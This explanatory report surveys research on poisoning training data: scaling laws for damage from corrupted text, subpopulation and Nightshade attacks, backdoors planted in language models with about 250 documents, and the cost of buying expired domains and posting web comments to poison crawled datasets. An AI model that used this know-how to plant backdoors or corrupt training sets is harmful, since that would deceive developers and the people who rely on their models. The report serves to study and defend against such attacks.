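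### Training on gibberish and French

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions. A perplexity of 36 is equivalent to the uncertainty of picking from 36 equally likely tokens. Halder and colleagues write Δ for the relative rise in perplexity over a model trained on clean data with the same architecture, token budget and learning-rate schedule.

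The models follow the design of OLMo, a family of openly published language models, and train on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Larger models get more tokens:

| Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 8.7 | 64 |
| 388 | 12.8 | 33 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 28 |
| 774 | 16.5 | 21 |
| 1,287 | 39.9 | 31 |

These budgets come from a formula in earlier research on scaling, except that the largest model's is about twice what the formula gives.

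The poison consists of short chats in which the user's message contains a trigger, an unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant replies with random characters in one kind of chat and with a French translation of the opening of an English document in the other. A script inserts these chats at random places among the clean documents until they reach the chosen share of tokens. The shares are larger than in most backdoor research because the aim is to measure overall quality.

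This is probably a mild form of poison. The trigger marks where gibberish follows, and ordinary web text almost never contains it. A model that learned this association perfectly could predict clean text nearly as well as one trained without the poison.

The chats may also repeat many times. The script draws on a pool of 100,000 chats, or tens of millions of tokens if each chat has a few hundred. A 1% share of 16.5 billion tokens is 165 million, so if a whole run used one pool, the model would see each chat several times even at that share.

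### What the exponent means

Halder and colleagues fit the results with

Δ ≈ Cλᵃ

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope a. C is the height the line would reach at a share of 100%. The table shows why the exponent matters, using a made-up starting point of a 5% rise in perplexity at a 10% share:

| Exponent a | Δ at λ = 10% | Δ at λ = 1% | Δ at λ = 0.1% | Reduction for each tenfold fall in λ |
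|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.16% | 0.005% | 32-fold |
| 2 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 100-fold |

The quadratic law predicts an exponent of 2. If the true exponent is 1, someone who measures the damage at 10% corruption and extrapolates quadratically to 0.1% will underestimate the damage at 0.1% by a factor of 100.

Both a and C change during training. According to Halder and colleagues, the exponent starts near 1, then falls in the smaller models and rises in the larger ones. After each model has trained on its full token budget, both a and C are higher for larger models.

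A higher C doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Suppose poison raises two models' perplexity by 2% at a 10% share, but one has an exponent of 1 and the other 1.5. Their values of C are then 0.2 and 0.63. At a 1% share, perplexity rises by 0.06% in the model with the higher C, compared with 0.2% in the other. Part of the increase in C therefore comes from extending a steeper line to 100%. A larger model with a higher a and C is more fragile than a smaller one only above the share where their lines cross.

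Comparing the models at their full training budgets also mixes the effect of model size with that of training length, because the larger models train on more tokens and the exponent changes as training continues.

### Why might the exponent be a fraction?

The quadratic law assumes that training reaches the lowest point of the loss, but real training stops earlier. Halder and colleagues approximate the loss near a late checkpoint as a quadratic bowl. Let T be the training time after that checkpoint, measured by summing the learning rate over the steps. In a direction with curvature x, training covers a fraction 1 − e^(−xT) of the distance to the bottom. If T is 100, training covers essentially all of the distance in a direction with curvature 0.1, but only 9.5% in a direction with curvature 0.001.

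Poison pushes the parameters along the same directions. With unlimited training time, a push of strength g moves them by g/x in a direction with curvature x, which is a large distance if the direction is nearly flat. In time T the push moves them by at most gT, so a short training run limits the damage in nearly flat directions.

In this model, the error from clean text that the model hasn't yet learned falls as T^(−r), while the movement caused by poison grows as T^s, with r larger than s. The excess loss then has four parts:

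| Source of the excess loss | Dependence on share | Change over training |
|---|---|---|
| Poison damage already present at the checkpoint | λ | Shrinks |
| Mismatch between the best parameters for training and for test data | λ | Grows as T^s |
| Clean text not yet learned | λ | Shrinks as T^(s−r) |
| The movement caused by poison on its own | λ² | Grows as T^(2s) |

None of these contains a fractional power of λ. One appears only if the training time is tied to the share. For larger models, Halder and colleagues focus on the point where the third and fourth parts are equal. Ignoring constants, this happens when λT^(s−r) = λ²T^(2s), or T = λ^(−1/(r+s)). Substituting this T into either part gives

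Δ ≈ λᵃ, with a = 2r/(r + s)

The simplest choices are s = ½ and r = (1 + α)/2, where α is the exponent that describes how common nearly flat directions are. The measured α of about 0.33 in the 168-million-parameter model gives a ≈ 1.14. With a tenfold smaller corrupted share, the damage at the crossover would then be about 14 times smaller, and the crossover would come about seven times later in training.

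They argue that the second part matters more for smaller models, which have a larger mismatch between training and test data. In that case the exponent starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as training approaches the point where the second and fourth parts are equal. This would explain why a is higher in larger models. The explanation for C is less clear, apart from the effect of extending a steeper line.

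This is difficult to apply to the experiments, because they compare different poison shares after about the same number of training tokens. At a fixed T, the model gives a sum of a term in λ and a term in λ², which can look like a fractional power over a limited range. If the two terms are equal at a 5% share, for example, the damage rises 25-fold between 1% and 10%, which looks like an exponent of 1.4. An exponent between 1 and 2 therefore doesn't require the special relation between T and λ. Halder and colleagues do argue that a linear term alone cannot explain the exponents in their stronger models. Measurements over a wider range of shares could help distinguish a sum of the two terms from a true power law, because the sum would curve upwards on logarithmic axes while the power law would stay straight.

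Exponents below 1 are harder to explain this way, because if both terms are positive, their sum at a fixed T always has a slope between 1 and 2. The predicted fall towards 0 in smaller models is possible only if T changes with λ.

The power laws follow mathematically from the assumptions, but several of those assumptions are unproven for real language models:

- The loss stays quadratic near a late checkpoint, and the optimiser's scaling of each parameter stays fixed. Halder and colleagues cite a test in which this approximation predicted the training loss over windows of up to 10% of a run.
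- The power law for curvature continues all the way down to zero. The evidence comes from one model at one checkpoint.
- In the flattest directions, the unlearned clean signal, the effect of poison and the curvature of the test loss also follow power laws.
- The experiments stop near the crossover time.

If these assumptions held over a whole training run, adding clean data would still reduce the damage from a fixed number of poisoned examples, but more slowly than the quadratic law predicts, because training time grows roughly in proportion to N while the poisoned share falls as 1/N. With s = ½, the fourth part would fall as 1/N instead of 1/N², and the second only as 1/√N. If the poisoned share were fixed, both parts would grow with N. These rates are only suggestive, because the approximation has support only in windows far shorter than a whole run.

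Halder and colleagues also exactly solve a simpler problem, a linear regression in which each example carries information about just one parameter. The learner limits the influence of extreme values, using the best limit for each poison share. Poison shifts every parameter slightly when each has plenty of clean examples, but when clean examples are scarce, most parameters receive no poisoned examples and a few are badly wrong. For one setting of the heavy tail, the damage scales with the poison share to the power 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a tenfold smaller share reduces the damage 10-fold in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second.

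For this reason, the language model results may not extend to very small shares of corrupted data. Halder and colleagues expect their law to hold only when the share is at least comparable to the ratio of effective parameters to effective data, and they call for more experiments below that level.

### How much extra data makes up for corruption?

Subramanyam and colleagues fit the test loss with

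L = E + B/(D^β Q^γ)

where D is the number of training tokens and Q is the quality of the data, from just above 0 to 1. Q is one minus the share of corrupted samples, so Q = 0.9 when 10% are corrupted. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Their general law also has a term for model size, but each task uses only one model, so E includes it here.

The researchers trained a small eight-layer language model on 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens of C4, and a 133-million-parameter English-to-German translation model on 0.5, 1 or 2 million sentence pairs. For each size, they drew three datasets and corrupted the samples at seven levels from 0% to 50%, which makes 63 runs per task. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones for language modelling and blanked out half for translation.

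The corrupted samples replace clean ones. At Q = 0.5, half the samples are corrupted but only about a quarter of the tokens are wrong.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Extra data to offset 10% corruption | Extra data to offset 50% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 11% | 102% |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 8% | 62% |

Here the extra data is as corrupted as the rest. For example, if a tenth of a developer's 10 billion C4 tokens were in corrupted samples, the developer would need about 11.1 billion tokens in total to match 10 billion clean ones.

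The law can be written as E + B/(D · Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective amount of data is D · Q^(γ/β). For translation, this amount falls more slowly than Q, but for language modelling it falls almost exactly in proportion to Q, as if each corrupted sample contributed nothing even though half its tokens are intact. That is still a much smaller loss of data than under random label flips, where the effective amount is multiplied by (1 − 2η)² and 10% corruption would require 56% more data. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to corruption than simple theory predicts because γ is below 1, but γ describes the loss rather than the amount of useful data, which depends on γ/β.

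The estimates depend on how the researchers train and test the model. The fitted γ for language modelling was nearly the same at learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.001, but fell to 0.04 at a rate so low that the model barely learned. On a separate test set, γ was about 0.34 and γ/β about 0.86, so offsetting 10% corruption would take about 9.5% more data.

### Does more data repair the damage at a fixed share?

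The language modelling runs also show how damage changes as the dataset grows at a fixed level of corruption. The table gives the rise in perplexity over clean training on the same number of tokens, averaged over the three repeats. The last column is the exponent that would connect the 10% and 50% results if the damage followed a power law.

| Training tokens | 10% corrupted | 50% corrupted | Fitted law at 50% | Apparent exponent |
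|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.9% | 35% | 36% | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 1.7% | 14% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.9% | 9% | 5% | 1.4 |

More data reduces the damage at both levels of corruption, but each increase helps less than the one before. With half the samples corrupted, the first tenfold increase in data cuts the excess loss by a factor of 2.3, and the second by a factor of 1.5. The fitted law predicts a factor of 2.5 both times. At 10 billion tokens, the law overestimates the clean loss and underestimates the corrupted loss.

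If the fitted values of E and β are right, offsetting 50% corruption at 10 billion tokens would therefore take about 3.3 times as much data, rather than twice as much. If corruption also raises E, no amount of data of the same quality would repair all the damage.

A permanent increase in loss is plausible because a model trained on partly random text learns to assign some probability to random tokens. At Q = 0.5, a model that couldn't distinguish corrupted samples from clean ones would have to assign about a quarter of its probability to random tokens, which would keep its loss on clean text about 0.29 higher (−ln 0.75). The measured excess loss at 10 billion tokens is 0.087, so the model evidently identifies most clean text from its context. It may still lose some accuracy near the start of a passage, where there is little context.

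The law's assumption that β is the same at every quality may also be wrong. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* reports on more than 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of a dataset. Removing duplicates, filtering and rewriting text changed the scaling exponents as well as the constants in front of them. These are ways of cleaning data, but random corruption could have a similar effect.

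### How do the two laws compare?

The apparent exponent in the table rises with the amount of training, from about 1.1 to 1.4. The larger OLMo-style models show a similar pattern, even though the model and the corruption are different. The three repeats at a given size differ by up to 0.3, so the increase between 1 and 10 billion tokens is uncertain.

Cλᵃ gives the damage from each poison share at a fixed token budget, and both C and a have to be measured again when the budget changes. The data-quality law covers several budgets with one set of constants, so it can be used to calculate how much extra data would offset the damage. However, when the poison share is small, Q^(−γ) is about 1 + γλ, so this law implies that damage is proportional to the share and can't reproduce an exponent that changes with the budget.

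The two laws also differ on how much dilution helps. If the number of corrupted samples is fixed, ten times as much data cuts the excess loss about 25-fold under the data-quality law and 100-fold under the quadratic law. If the number of corrupted samples also grew tenfold, keeping their share the same, the data-quality law would give only a 2.5-fold reduction. Neither study directly tested a fixed number of corrupted samples.

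The data-quality law also helps explain the damage in the OLMo-style runs. At a 10% poison share, the 774-million-parameter model loses about 1.65 billion of its 16.5 billion clean tokens. In the smaller model that Subramanyam and colleagues used, the fitted law implies that this loss alone would raise perplexity by about 0.6%. The effect is nearly proportional to the poison share, so it would pull the measured exponent towards 1.

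### Random corruption and deliberate attacks

Neither group designed its poison to do as much damage as possible. With image classifiers, optimising the poison makes an enormous difference, as the gap between label flipping and gradient canceling showed. We can't tell from the language model results whether optimised text would have a similar advantage, or whether its damage would scale with the same exponent.

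An attacker would probably avoid the features that make this corruption easy to isolate. The poison could look like ordinary text and encourage wrong predictions in common contexts, rather than follow a rare trigger or fill a passage with random tokens. The attacker could also adapt the poison to the size of the clean dataset, whereas these experiments use the same kind of corruption whatever the poisoned share. Designing such poison for a large language model would take a lot of computation. An attacker might use a much smaller model as a stand-in, but neither study tests whether that would work.

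Average perplexity can also fail to show damage that affects only a few inputs, such as a backdoor. Anthropic found that about the same number of poisoned documents could backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

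## When can a small share of poison escape dilution?

A small share of poison can escape dilution if it is concentrated on a subject with few clean examples. But ruining accuracy on a rare subject barely changes overall accuracy, because few test examples involve that subject. Overall accuracy drops a lot only if the attacker poisons many subjects at once or the damage spreads beyond the poisoned ones.

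### Local and overall ratios

The local ratio is the number of poisoned examples in one group of the data divided by the number of clean examples in that group. In the earlier averaging example, the attacker put 1,500 poisoned numbers into a category with 1,500 clean ones, so the local ratio was 100%, although the overall ratio was 0.03%.

More clean data lowers the local ratio only if some of it belongs to the same group as the poison. Groups are less separate in a real network, though, because they share parameters. For example, pictures of cellos may help the network recognise violins.

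### A regression model with an exact solution

In the regression model that Halder and colleagues solved, groups are completely separate, because each example affects only one parameter. The model has P parameters and n training examples, and each example goes to a randomly chosen parameter. Every parameter has the same true value after rescaling. A clean example has the correct label and a weight U, while a poisoned example has a weight of 1 and a label that is too high by s. If a parameter receives k poisoned examples, and its clean examples have a total weight of S, least squares gives it an error of

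s · k / (S + k)

The table uses s = 10 and gives every clean example a weight of 1.

| Clean examples per parameter | Poison share λ | Parameters that receive poison | Error on each of these | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 3.3 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | Nearly all | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | Nearly all | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

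With two clean examples per parameter, a single poisoned example dominates the estimate of any parameter it affects. Reducing the poisoned share λ means that fewer parameters are wrong, but the error in each stays the same size, so the damage is proportional to λ. With 100,000 clean examples per parameter, reducing λ shrinks each error instead. The damage depends on the square of these errors, so it is proportional to λ².

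The full model also has heavy-tailed clean data. The probability that a clean example's weight exceeds t is t^(−q), so a lower q means more extreme weights. The learner caps the influence of large values at a level τ. A low cap throws away information from the rare, heavily weighted clean examples. A high cap lets the poison do more harm, because the attacker sets s in proportion to τ. Ignoring constant factors, the excess loss is

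- τ^(−q) + λτ² with few clean examples per parameter
- (τ^(−(q−1)) + λτ)² with many clean examples per parameter

The best cap τ makes the two terms in each formula about equal. With few clean examples, that happens at τ = λ^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is proportional to λ^(q/(q+2)). With many clean examples, it happens at τ = λ^(−1/q), and the damage is proportional to λ^(2−2/q).

| q | Exponent, few clean examples | Exponent, many clean examples | Damage reduction from a 100-fold smaller share: few | Many |
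|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 7-fold | 22-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 22-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Very large | 1 | 2 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

When clean examples are scarce, the exponent is always below 1, so cutting the share of poison reduces the damage less than proportionally. Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of examples per parameter fell. The order reverses only for extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24.

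These exponents assume that the number of examples per parameter stays the same as the share falls. If the developer adds clean data without adding parameters, S grows for every parameter, and at a fixed cap the damage from a fixed number of poisoned examples eventually falls as 1/n². If the number of parameters grows with the data, as it might when the new data covers new subjects, the damage falls only as 1/n, for the same reason as in the averaging example with many small categories.

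In this model, each example affects one parameter, so damage can't spread to the others. Halder and colleagues leave examples that involve several parameters as an open problem.

### How much can a ruined group cost?

For any division of the test set into groups, the overall accuracy drop is

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

where p is the fraction of test examples in a group and d is the accuracy drop within it. A class with 0.1% of the test examples can lose at most 100 points, so ruining it costs at most 0.1 points overall if the other classes are unaffected. In a test set of 10,000 images, that is ten extra mistakes.

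An attacker can try to ruin many rare classes. Suppose each one takes a local ratio of r. The attacker then needs r times the number of clean examples in all the targeted classes together. If classes are as common in the test set as in the clean training data, m poisoned examples can ruin at most a fraction m/(rN) of the test set. With ε_d = m/N, this gives

largest overall drop = 100 points × ε_d / r

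up to a maximum of 100 points. The size of the classes cancels out. If r is 100%, a 10-point drop in a training set of one million takes 100,000 poisoned examples, whether the attacker ruins 100 classes of 1,000 or 1,000 classes of 100. With ten million clean examples, the same drop takes a million poisoned ones. If the attacker still has only 100,000, the largest possible drop falls to 1 point. Concentrating the poison therefore doesn't stop dilution.

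Ruining classes one by one is also weaker than the best attacks on the whole model if each class takes a local poison ratio of r = 100%. An overall ratio of 3% could then lower accuracy by at most 3 points, whereas gradient canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points at the same overall ratio. Ruining classes one by one would match this only if r were about 22% or less.

A small share of poison can do more damage if rare classes count for more in testing than in training. Suppose a training set has 1,000 classes, 500 of which have only 20 clean examples each, and the test set contains every class equally often. An attacker can add one poisoned example for each clean example in those 500 classes, 10,000 in total, and could lower test accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Adding millions of clean examples to the other 500 classes would lower the overall share of poison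 but might not repair any of the damage.

### Attacks on subpopulations

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested how much damage an attacker can do within a small group of similar inputs. The attacker trains a model on separate data of the same kind as the victim's, then uses the model's internal representation to sort its own data into 100 clusters and picks one as the target. The attacker then takes examples from that cluster, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training set.

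The table shows the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected groups. VGG-16 is an image network and BERT is a language model, and both were pretrained on other data.

| Data and model | Clean training examples | Average group size | Local ratio 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 25,000 | 121 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
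| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 25,000 | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 7,000 | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 12,500 | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

In one case, 126 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 set, gave a group an error of 74%. But these groups are the most vulnerable, so an attacker who wanted to lower overall accuracy would soon have to target groups that are harder to damage. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that groups in a census dataset still differ widely in vulnerability under stronger attacks, so the local ratio matters but doesn't determine the damage alone.

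Jagielski and colleagues also measured collateral damage, the accuracy drop outside the targeted group. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a local ratio of 100%, it averaged 1.3 points. If a typical target group makes up 0.7% of the test set, as it does of the training set, the overall drop is about

0.007 × 61.6 + 0.993 × 1.3 ≈ 0.4 + 1.3 = 1.7 points

About three-quarters of the overall drop comes from outside the group the attacker chose, a surprisingly large side effect for about 180 mislabelled images. With ResNet-18, label flipping at a 3% ratio lowered overall accuracy by only 0.16 points. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the difference. In one test on film reviews, accuracy outside the targeted groups rose by 0.29 points.

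Splitting the data into more clusters means each one takes less poison to attack but matters less to overall accuracy. The results were similar with 50, 100, 200 or 400 clusters, but at 400, some clusters had no test images, so ruining one of them would have no measurable effect on test accuracy.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on defences for two-class learners that make a separate decision for each group. If a set of n examples consists of k groups, an attacker who adds at most n/k poisoned examples can change such a learner's behaviour with probability above one half. The smallest group has at most n/k examples, so the attacker can match it in number. As k grows, the share of poison needed to damage one group can become very small. But matching every group takes n poisoned examples, or 100% of the original set's size. The Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes a similar limit on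 how much poison a defence can tolerate on a single input.

Real networks don't make entirely separate decisions. Even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, no group's accuracy fell to zero.

### Rare concepts in image generators

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked models that generate images from written prompts. Developers train these models on captioned images, and most subjects appear in only a small share of the captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, and over 92% of nouns each appear in less than 0.04%, though 0.04% is still 240,000 images.

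The Nightshade attack starts with a photograph of a dog and a caption that mentions a dog. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that a person still sees a dog, but the model's image-processing component detects features of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these images draws cats when a user asks for dogs. About 100 poisoned images are usually enough, compared with 500 to 1,000 if the attacker puts dog captions on pictures of cats.

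One model was trained from scratch on a million images, of which an average of 2,260 related to each targeted concept. For a concept of that size, 100 poisoned images equal 0.01% of the whole clean set but 4.4% of the concept's clean images. When Shan and colleagues added more clean images related to the targeted concept, the poison needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion, averaging about 2% of the concept's clean data. Adding clean images of a concept therefore still dilutes the poison aimed at it. If the 2% figure held in a much larger training set, a concept with 240,000 clean images would need 4,800 poisoned ones.

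The other three models had already trained on hundreds of millions of images. Shan and colleagues updated them on 100,000 new clean images plus the poison. If 0.1% of the new captions mention dogs, the update contains only about 100 clean pictures of dogs, so 100 poisoned ones bring the ratio of poisoned to clean dog pictures to 100%. The experiment shows that a small update can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but it doesn't show that 100 poisoned images would survive dilution among 600 million in a single training run. After an update with 500 poisoned images and then training on another 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

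The damage also spreads to related concepts. Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, and measured how often the model generated the wrong image for other concepts. They grouped the other concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the model's representation of text.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong images, 100 poisoned examples | Wrong images, 300 poisoned examples |
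|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also draw the wrong thing up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows little or no damage. If all 2,000 concepts counted equally and the normal rate of wrong images were 5%, poisoning one concept with 100 images would raise the overall rate by about 1.1 percentage points. The poisoned concept accounts for only 0.04 points of that increase. Nearly all the rest comes from the 70 concepts closest to it, so a bound calculated as if the other concepts were unaffected would underestimate the damage about 27-fold.

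Shan and colleagues then poisoned many concepts at once, using 100 poison images per concept, and measured the whole model's quality in two ways. The alignment score measures how well images match their prompts (higher is better). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The ratios in the table again assume 100,000 clean update images.

| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned images | Poison ratio | Alignment score | FID |
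|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 25% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A model that outputs random noise | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, the model also drew noticeably worse pictures for prompts that nobody had targeted, such as "a person" and "seashell". Each concept still had only a small number of poisoned images, but together they amounted to one for every four clean images in the update. The model that trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage, or 50,000 poisoned images against a million clean ones. That 5% ratio is lower but still large for an attacker who relies on planting images on the web.

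The curve shows diminishing returns. FID rises by 1.35 per thousand images over the first 10,000, by 0.74 over the next 15,000 and by 0.31 over the last 25,000. By the end, however, the output is close to random noise, so its quality can't fall much further.

Shan and colleagues suggest that the general collapse happens because all concepts rely on the same coarse visual features, and mismatched images and captions damage the part of the model that connects text to images. They did not test this explanation. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) calls the collapse "implosion" and likewise links it to conflicting text-image pairs.

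### Backdoors in language models

Backdoors can succeed with an extremely small share of poison. In the experiments behind Anthropic's finding about model size, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model (13 billion parameters), 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Clean text hardly dilutes this poison because it almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no competing evidence about what should follow. Ordinary test text almost never contains the trigger either, so even a perfect backdoor contributes almost nothing to the sum over test groups, and its success rate is a poor guide to overall accuracy. In a related experiment, Souly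 and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks without the trigger, its accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean model's.

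## Is a fixed poisoned share realistic for data collected from the web?

A fixed poisoned share of a few percent is probably unrealistic for one attacker targeting a very large web dataset. It is more plausible for small datasets, and for poison or junk that comes from many publishers. In 2022, expired web domains held 0.71% of the images in one collection of about 400 million, well short of the 3% common in experiments.

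### How the attacker's count can grow with the data

As the clean set grows, the poison count might stay the same, grow in proportion, or grow more slowly. One formula covers all three:

m = cNˢ

Here c reflects the attacker's resources, and s lies between 0 and 1. The fixed-count threat model is s = 0 and the fixed-fraction model is s = 1. When poison is rare, the share λ is nearly m/N, or cN^(s−1). If damage follows Cλᵃ, then

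damage ≈ C · cᵃ · N^(−a(1−s))

The table shows what happens when the clean set becomes 100 times larger.

| s | Rise in poison count | Fall in share | Fall in damage, a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 25-fold | 4-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | None | None | None | None |

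This assumes that C and a stay the same as the data grows, although Halder and colleagues found that both change during training.

Poison can also become a larger part of a model's total error while the damage shrinks, because the error from limited data shrinks too. If that error falls as N^(−b), poison's part grows whenever s is above 1 − b/a. In the averaging example, b = 1 and a = 2, so the threshold is s = 0.5, which matches the earlier result of √N outliers. For the language models that Subramanyam and colleagues trained, b is about 0.4 and a was about 1.4 in the largest runs, so the threshold is near 0.7.

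The value of s depends on both the attacker and where the developer gets more data. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 pages in a crawl of one billion. A developer who trains on a random tenth of the crawl gets about 1,000 of them, and one who trains on half gets about 5,000. The poisoned share stays at about 0.001% as the sample grows, even though the attacker adds no pages. Once the developer has used the whole crawl and starts adding licensed books, the count stays at 10,000 and the share falls.

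### What $60 and $1,000 could buy

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions. Users have to download the images from the original websites, so whoever owns a site's domain at that time decides which images they get. The attacker can't change the captions, and each poisoned image replaces a clean one.

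At July 2023 prices, domains holding 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, cost less than $60 a year. A 3% share would be about 12 million images, 300 times as many. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Within reach for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
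| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Each further image costs more, assuming the attacker first buys the domains with the most images per dollar. In LAION-400M, the first 40,000 images cost $60, or about $1.50 per thousand. Raising the budget to $1,000 adds roughly 163,000 images at about $5.80 per thousand. A 3% share would therefore cost more than $18,000, which is 300 times the price of the first 0.01%.

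The supply of expired domains is also limited. Together they held about 2.9 million LAION-400M images, a quarter of what a 3% share requires, and not all the domains were for sale. Other buyers may also push prices up. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, criminals spend millions on expired domains to spread malware, so some attackers have budgets far above $60, but they also compete for the same domains.

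In the $1,000 column, the number of images an attacker could control grows roughly as N^0.7 across all ten datasets. This is weak evidence about the true exponent, because the smaller datasets are also older and their domains have had more time to expire. Still, $1,000 bought control of many more images in the large datasets than in the small ones, though a smaller share of each dataset.

These shares are small for an indiscriminate attack. At low budgets, gradient canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 4.7 points per percentage point of poison. At the same rate, a share of 0.01% would lower accuracy by about 0.05 points, and 0.05% by about 0.2 points. These estimates only indicate the order of magnitude, because the rate comes from a much smaller dataset and an attacker with full knowledge of the training data. Targeted attacks need far less poison. Carlini and colleagues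 made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M.

### Has this exposure changed since?

The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who checks the hashes can discard every image that has changed since the maintainers collected it, which blocks this attack.

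The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. A developer who requires a match loses two-thirds of the dataset, so many would understandably leave the check off.

Three newer datasets came out without hashes after the warning. Expired domains held between 0.09% and 0.24% of their images, and $1,000 would have bought enough domains to control at least 0.01% to 0.02%. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the survey since 2023, so current shares and prices are uncertain. A developer who downloads one of the older datasets today without checking the hashes is probably more exposed than before, because more domains will have expired. But Carlini and colleagues found no sign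 in 2022 that anyone had used this attack on the two datasets they checked.

### From crawled pages to training examples

An attacker's share of the web isn't the same as a share of the training set, because developers discard most of what they collect and use some of the rest more than once. The poison ratio makes the conversion simple:

ratio in training = ratio in the crawl × (k_poison / k_clean) × (w_poison / w_clean)

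Here k is the fraction of examples that survive filtering and deduplication, and w is the average number of times the developer trains on each one that survives. If filters keep a tenth of the clean pages and a tenth of the poisoned ones, the number of poisoned pages falls tenfold but the ratio of poisoned to clean pages doesn't change. Filtering lowers the ratio only if it removes poisoned pages at a higher rate than clean ones.

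In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured these losses for text that an attacker posts as comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments in saved copies of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and then applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set for language models.

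| Step | Fraction that passes | Left, as a share of crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The final 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, including those the filters remove. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but that is a share of what remains after filtering. Pages with ordinary comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages. If 7.2% were typical of the whole crawl, poisoned pages would make up about 1.9% of the documents that survive.

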